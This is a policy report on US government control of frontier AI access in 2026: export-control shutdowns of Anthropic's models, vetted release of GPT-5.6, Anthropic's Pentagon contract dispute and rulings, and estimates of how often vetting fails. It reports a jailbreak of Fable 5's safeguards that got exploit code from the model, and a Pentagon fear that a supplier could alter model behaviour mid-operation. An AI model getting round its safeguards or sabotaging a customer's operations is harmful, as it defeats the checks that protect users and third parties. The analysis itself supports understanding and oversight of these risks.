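In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even though customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Until then, the two companies had mostly decided for themselves who could use their strongest models.

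### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for government review of AI models. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over concerns that the order could make US companies less competitive, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

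The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the process. It has three steps:

1. The government tests a model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
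3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The order does not define "trusted partner". Its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The companies' own programmes tend to reach defenders like these late.

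The order also states that nothing in this process authorises the government to require a licence for releasing a model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, notes that the order sets no penalty for not taking part. But it suggests that developers that don't take part might be at a disadvantage when they apply for government contracts or early access to other models.

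### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also provides much of Anthropic's computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Several technology firms raised security concerns with the White House, and a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was the most influential. This account comes from a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also published, as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

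On Friday, June 12, officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what the problem was, because the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had not revealed significant concerns. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the licence requirement and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

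The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations said Anthropic had been happy to discuss it.

The table shows who could use each model over the following weeks.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
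|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | No customers | Roughly 100 organisations on a government list | Roughly 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations; other partners still waiting | Approved customers only |

Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, exempted the organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left Fable 5 restricted, so for four days nobody could use the version built for the public, while the listed organisations could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards.

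On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

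### How serious the jailbreak was

In his first letter, Lutnick named foreign spies as the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, so a complete jailbreak would have given those services Mythos's hacking skills.

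Anthropic replied that the reported method removed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, said the method was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already public.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published two and a half weeks later, gave more detail. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

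If these results are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some people without that interest agreed. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the research, said it did not describe a jailbreak at all. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

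The government still had some reason for caution. Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable, and a skilled attacker who kept working on the method might have got more. Anthropic answers that it had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak may unlock only some of this harmless material. As of June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

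Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement also inconveniences honest programmers.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

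### Why everyone lost access

The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for all customers, including Americans.

An AI company usually has an email address for each customer, and often payment details and a network address. These may suggest where someone is, but they don't establish nationality, since an American can work from Paris and a Canadian can live in Texas. Nationality is even harder to determine for users of business accounts, because the AI company may not know the employees' names.

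Even the identity checks in the access programmes would not necessarily have helped, because a driving licence can confirm someone's name and age without showing citizenship. Anthropic would have needed passports or similar documents. At Wybitul's estimate of just under $2 per check, verifying 100 million users would cost nearly $200 million, and many users would object to handing over a passport to use a chatbot.

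It was unclear whom the letter covered. The New York Times reported that the restrictions applied to green-card holders, foreign citizens with a right to live permanently in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it "absurd" to keep US models from Canadians with green cards while allowing chip exports to China. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says the definition behind the order excludes lawful residents. On that reading, Anthropic would have had to know each customer's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

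A company can only enforce a rule about who may use a model as precisely as it can identify its users. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic's records did not identify users by nationality, so the rule excluded everyone. The June 26 exemption worked because it named organisations, which Anthropic could check. It covered all their employees, including foreigners, so Anthropic did not have to ask about anyone's nationality.

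A drawback of listing organisations is that the list includes every foreigner whom a listed company employs and excludes every American whose employer is not on it. If the concern was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, a person's employer is probably a better guide to risk than their nationality, but the list then depends on each company knowing its own staff.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

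Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS, the department's export control agency, can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

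Both grounds concern exports, and it is doubtful that answering a customer's question counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. These opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS does not yet have this power.

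For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as a shipment to that person's home country. The rule applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user sends questions and gets answers, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule could still apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers, since some of them may work with the weights directly.

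The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the rules do not count sharing the compiled version as a deemed export.

The analogy is less convincing when the copying is on an industrial scale, as in the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese labs. But such campaigns might justify limits on bulk use or on particular countries, which would be much narrower than a ban on all foreign users.

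The order's breadth is a second weakness. The military intelligence regulation names specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking capabilities supports the government's fear of foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

Four representatives from both parties raised a third problem in a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed.

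Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the directive in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had managed to cut off only foreigners. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the directive exceeded the government's powers. Legion also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from such controls.

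Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored the access Legion wanted. No court appears to have ruled in the case by early December 2026. The government's legal theory is not known to have been tested in any court, and the government could use it against another company.

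### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government restricted access to GPT-5.6 without requiring a licence. It asked OpenAI to delay a broad release, and on June 26 OpenAI opened the model to roughly 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold, so its safety framework did not require limiting access to so few customers. But OpenAI supported a phased release, because combining the model with other tools might create risks the company had not foreseen.

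OpenAI complied but objected, calling the arrangement a short-term step that it did not want to become "the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. GPT-5.6 Sol later went on general sale.

The criticism came from both sides of politics. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June. By the end of the month, he was warning that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

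For an AI company, a government request had become little different from an order. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon. A request also leaves less for a court to review, because an excluded customer may have no formal decision to challenge.

### The list of trusted partners

In July, CNBC reported that officials had taken over choosing who received models more generally. Quartz (2026), relaying the report, says that a new programme called Gold Eagle would require Anthropic and OpenAI to get Washington's approval before including partners in the launch of a new model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the requirement already covered the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

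A White House official denied this, saying that the administration does not approve releases, that companies deal with it voluntarily, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is hard to reconcile with events in June, when Lutnick's annex determined who could use Mythos 5 and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was open only to customers the administration had approved. The evidence for July is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. The companies may have formally made the decisions while officials objected to names they disliked, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

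Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. The June order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gave it no power to approve customers.

The government finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but kept it from the public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 7 that many details were confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text in September. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer who knew the test could train a model to do badly on it, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who can become a trusted partner.

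The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, yet it was unclear who belonged. A firm missing from the government's list may not know whether officials rejected it or never considered it, whereas a security firm that fails to get into one of Anthropic's tiers can read the entry conditions and apply again after seven days. Early access is commercially valuable, so this uncertainty is also relevant to who gains power from such lists.

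### Britain's testers and other foreign users

The June directive also cut off allies. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the order stopped some of the people looking for the kind of weakness that had worried the US government.

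In September, City AM reported a request that US testers see new models before the British institute does. The June 2 order already lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If companies apply that rule to the institute and don't delay the release, the institute will have less time to find problems before a model goes on sale.

According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI. When Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on July 1, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for foreign members of Glasswing.

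### The government's role by December 2026

After the summer, the government continued to help vet users, mainly for the most sensitive uses, such as Anthropic's Specialized Access tier and its programme for life scientists. Anthropic has not published the criteria officials use, so a company that tests power grids may meet every condition on Anthropic's help page and still not know what the government will consider.

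Anthropic seems to have more freedom over Defense Access, since its two-day target would leave officials little time to examine each applicant. A small security firm can therefore get Mythos 5.2, though with stricter safeguards. Only about 100 organisations could use an earlier version of the model in late June.

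## Enforcing usage agreements, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The usage agreement is the main legal limit on what a customer may do with a model once they have access. It lets the AI company end access, keep logs, demand security measures and claim money. In some cases the company can also rely on computer-misuse law. All of these options depend on conditions the company may not be able to meet, and Anthropic met very few of them when its customer was the US military.

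### What a company can do about a breach

Ending access is the strongest remedy for a hosted model because the company can do it alone and within minutes, without going to court or knowing who is behind the account. Under its security programme, Anthropic reserves the right to do this at its "sole discretion". But the company has to notice the breach first, and by then the customer may already have the exploit or the protocol. A ban also has little effect on a customer who can easily get another account, as Alibaba apparently could.

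Logs help a company notice a breach and prove it later if the breach is visible in the requests. Reselling access often is, because many people with different habits start using one account. But an unauthorised penetration test may look exactly like an authorised one.

Security measures can prevent some breaches. The company can enforce a few of these measures itself, for instance by rejecting a login without a hardware key, but it mostly has to take the customer's word for others, such as background checks on staff.

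To claim money, the company has to find the customer, sue in a court that can enforce its judgment against them, and show a loss that money can repair. Often the loss falls mainly on third parties. If an approved tester breaks into a hospital, most of the harm is to the hospital and its patients, who have no contract with the tester. OpenAI's biology terms partly address this by making most customers pay for third parties' claims. That is a serious threat to a large drug company but little threat to a customer who has no assets or gave a false name, and payment could not reverse an epidemic.

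Computer-misuse law does not cover every misuse of a computer system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the main US hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An approved customer who asks a model for a forbidden exploit probably does not break that law either, for the same reason. The law is more useful against someone who logs in with a stolen key. Using the exploit on another person's system is a crime, but prosecutors have to act on it, and they need evidence.

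### What zero data retention removes

When a customer has zero data retention, classifiers can still block a request while the model is handling it. But the AI company keeps no text afterwards, so it cannot reread the conversation, connect harmless-looking requests from different weeks, or check old traffic when it learns about a new method of attack. If a victim complains, the company may know which account was active that day but not what the user asked for. It can still end the contract on suspicion, but it would have trouble proving a breach in court.

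Logs held by the customer would restore some of this. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, could automatically compare requests over time while the text stayed with the customer. But a dishonest customer could delete or edit the logs.

An AI company could reduce that risk by keeping a short code computed from each entry. If anyone changed the entry, the code would no longer match, and the company could detect the change without having read the text. The agreement would also have to treat missing logs as a breach, because otherwise a customer could hide violations by deleting the logs.

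### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special models named Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

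Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing these two bans. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov gave them, and the scoring system could not block anything. Once the Pentagon had a model running, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down, so it lacked the remedy that works best for a hosted model. The judge called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

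A lawsuit would not have helped much either. Companies can sue the US government for breach of contract, but they can usually win only money, which would not undo an unlawful killing or years of surveillance. Anthropic would also have needed to learn about the breach, and the evidence would probably have been classified.

Before the Pentagon came to treat the bans as a danger, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

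That autumn, while the two sides were discussing wider use of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

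Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before.

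### The arguments on both sides

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. For the surveillance ban, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would still allow too much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

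The government's main argument was about control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the Pentagon wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story on radio station WFMD's website.

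Even if the Pentagon wanted neither use, it had a reason to object to the bans, because somebody has to decide what counts as mass surveillance, or how much human involvement makes a weapon no longer autonomous. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say in that during a war, which is a reasonable concern. This is a stronger objection to the ban on surveillance, where Anthropic was in effect asking for more than Congress had required, than to the ban on autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was describing the limits of its own product.

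The Pentagon also feared sabotage. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. As evidence, he said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court's opinion connects the questioning with press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

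A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can do little except ask. In the dispute with the Pentagon, the fact that Anthropic had asked became part of the case against it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, for reasons reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. As announced, the measures would have barred a company from defence work if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. But government lawyers then told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, and later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

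The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which handles challenges under the other law, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic might never recover its financial losses, even if it won, according to the text of the order on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But they gave more weight to the military's interest in not having to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. (The Pentagon was in fact still using Claude on classified systems in its war with Iran after the designation, as CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out.)

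The final rulings came a month apart.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
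| No advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Lawful, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government's own conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the remaining reason, a lack of trust, did not justify a security designation, though the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

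The appeals judges used a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to refuse to allow it. Anthropic controls Claude's behaviour by training it and had refused to allow certain uses, so the majority did not need to find hostile intent.

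The judges were also not persuaded by Anthropic's best technical argument, that it cannot alter a model the Pentagon is already running. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas had said that everyone knew the Pentagon would need a new model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic trains each new model, so it could make the replacement refuse more requests.

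He was right that new versions can behave differently. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and decides when to switch. Tests can miss problems in any supplier's models, so that risk does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

Because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently, both courts could be right about what one is, and the appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because both courts were judging the motives behind largely the same events. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements, which contained most of the insults.

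Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and that the majority had extended it to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, likewise warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk.

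Their concern is justified for government purchasing, but it doesn't apply to the thousands of private customers in the access programmes, for whom a usage policy is still an ordinary contract.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

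### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. Because his January order covers every contract for AI services, suppliers that have signed since have presumably accepted "any lawful use" terms. The limit on how the Pentagon uses their AI is then the law, mostly as the government's own lawyers interpret it.

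OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its own. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company was blacklisted, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the layer does.

Unlike a contract clause, a technical layer can in principle refuse a request on a network that the supplier cannot see. But its decision has to be based on the request alone, and a request to match faces against a set of photographs does not show whose faces they are or whether a court approved the search. Commercial safeguards can also hinder legitimate government work. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

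The appeals ruling also makes such a layer legally risky. If declining to allow a function counts as denying it, a supplier whose safeguards block lawful military requests could face the same argument that succeeded against Anthropic.

### Monitoring on classified systems

For the supplier, classified use is much like zero data retention, except that the supplier doesn't run the model either. Claude Gov's risk scores are a form of customer-held log. They could help find a breach, but only if someone with access has a reason to look.

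Someone inside the government could do this, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, who already investigates misconduct there. A contract could require the Pentagon to keep the scores and the prompts behind them for a fixed period, and to let the inspector general compare them with the agreed limits. The supplier would learn only whether the inspector general had found a breach. This would answer the objection that a private company should not supervise military operations, but it would not satisfy a supplier that distrusts the government as a whole. It would also be pointless under an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves no agreed limits beyond the law.

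### Which breaches an agreement deters

A usage agreement deters customers who expect the AI company to notice a breach and who would lose more from a ban than they could gain from the breach. An established security firm is unlikely to resell its access or lend out spare seats, because unusual traffic may expose it and its staff need the model for their daily work. Rules about seats, sharing and account security therefore have a good chance of working with such firms.

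The same agreement does much less about a tester at that firm who secretly asks for an exploit to use on a former employer, because the request looks like the rest of the firm's work. The logs become useful when the victim reports the break-in, mainly as evidence for the police. If a customer used a false identity, the logs may not even identify the attacker, though they can help investigators connect several attacks.

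Under its agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic would have had no record of a breach and no credible threat to deter one. The two bans may still have had some effect, because officials and military lawyers often follow a contract whether or not the other side can check. The Pentagon also spent months trying to remove the bans, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been prepared to ignore them.

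## How much misuse vetting prevents

Usage agreements mainly restrain customers who have something to lose, so the amount of misuse depends heavily on how many of the other applicants vetting keeps out. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a misuse rate for its access programme. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models, but some may have gone undetected. Outsiders can therefore only make a rough estimate of the rate and state their assumptions.

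### A worked example

The estimate adds together two of the ways in which vetting can fail:

dangerous access = malicious applicants admitted + accounts leaked

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them mean harm. Vetting stops 90% of those 50 and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest applicants. Each year, 0.1% of approved accounts leak through theft, lending or resale. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

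The company admits five malicious applicants and 8,955 honest ones, and about nine accounts leak within a year. That makes about 14 cases of dangerous access, compared with 50 if the company had checked nobody. The company also refuses 995 honest applicants, about 22 for every malicious one it stops.

| Assumptions | Malicious applicants admitted | Accounts leaked in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
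| No vetting | 50 | Irrelevant, since anyone can sign up | 50 |
| 90% stopped, 0.1% leak | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 99% stopped, 0.1% leak | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 90% stopped, 0.05% leak | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 99% stopped, 0.05% leak | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Raising detection from 90% to 99% lowers the total only from about 14 to 9.5, because it doesn't reduce leaks. Halving the leak rate lowers it by the same amount. It may also burden honest users less, since a stricter check would probably refuse more of them, while using a hardware login key to reduce leaks is only a small nuisance.

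If 500 applicants were malicious instead of 50, a check that catches 90% of them would still admit 50, far more than the nine or so leaks, and better detection would become the priority. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

Each person in the example also applies only once. If malicious applicants had a 10% chance of getting in on each attempt, more than half would succeed within seven attempts. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Its reviewers can presumably see the earlier application, so reapplying under the same name should be less likely to succeed, but someone with several identities can start afresh with each one.

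An organisation's risk of a leak grows with its number of users. If each account has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a team that fills all 75 seats in Anthropic's Red Team tier has about a 7% chance of at least one leak that year, and a team that fills the 25 seats of the Specialized tier has about a 2.5% chance. This calculation treats leaks as independent, but an intruder who breaks into a firm's login system may get every account at once, so leaks could be rarer than the calculation implies but much larger when they happen.

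A leak may cause no harm, and the online group that got into Mythos Preview said it had done none. But a count of users doesn't reflect how much more harm a state's hackers could do than a bored teenager. Vetting probably catches careless applicants first, so if it stops 45 of 50 malicious applicants, the five who get through may be the most capable. Stopping 90% of malicious applicants could therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

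### How reliable identity checks are

The assumption that vetting stops 90% of malicious applicants is optimistic compared with some real checks. The DNA suppliers and company-formation agents that researchers tested did far worse, mostly because they misjudged the customer or the order. Government tests have examined a narrower question, whether remote identity checks can tell a real document or face from a fake.

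In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that check identity documents. Six missed its minimum standard for rejecting fakes, accepting genuine documents, or both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only two systems met the standard for rejecting fakes, and one of those still accepted nearly 5.7% of fakes. Another system refused 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

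Some products can realistically stop about 90% of forged documents. But the genuine documents in the test came only from Maryland and California, while AI companies have applicants from many countries. The department also kept the systems anonymous, so the results cannot be used to judge any particular AI company's supplier.

Face checks did better. When systems had to match a selfie to the photo on an ID, 10 of 16 met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). Another part of the programme tested whether 18 systems could spot a fake face shown to the camera, and the best one let none through (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). A system that caught every fake in one test may still miss deepfakes (realistic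 AI-generated images or video of a person), which keep improving.

Honest people fail these checks more often than the example assumes. The government contractor SAIC (2026) cites a study by the General Services Administration, a federal agency, in which the median of five systems accepted 85% of genuine users. At that rate, the programme in the example would refuse nearly 1,500 honest applicants instead of 995. The systems' performance also differed significantly between demographic groups, so the programme would refuse honest applicants from some groups more often than others.

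Combining several checks rejects more honest users, because an applicant has to pass every one. If three checks each accept 90% of honest people and make their mistakes independently, 73% of honest people pass all three. Homeland Security evaluated 3,024 combinations of document checks, face matching and fake-face detection, and the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users. A company can recover many of the honest people it rejects by letting them try again or having a person review the case, but each retry or review also gives impostors another chance to pass.

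### Borrowed identities

An identity check that works perfectly can still admit the wrong person if someone lends out their real identity. North Korea has placed remote workers in foreign companies this way, including hundreds of Fortune 500 companies. The scheme earns the country hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In October 2026, John Allen Kurrle Jr., an American defence contractor with top secret clearance, pleaded guilty to letting others apply for jobs in his name. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they made at least 88 applications and got nine job offers between June and October 2025. Kurrle says he did not know at the time that North Korea was involved.

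One of those jobs was on a generative AI project for part of the US military. The employer noticed on a video call that the new worker did not match Kurrle's age or appearance, and dismissed him before he did any work on the military contract. The longest job held in Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks.

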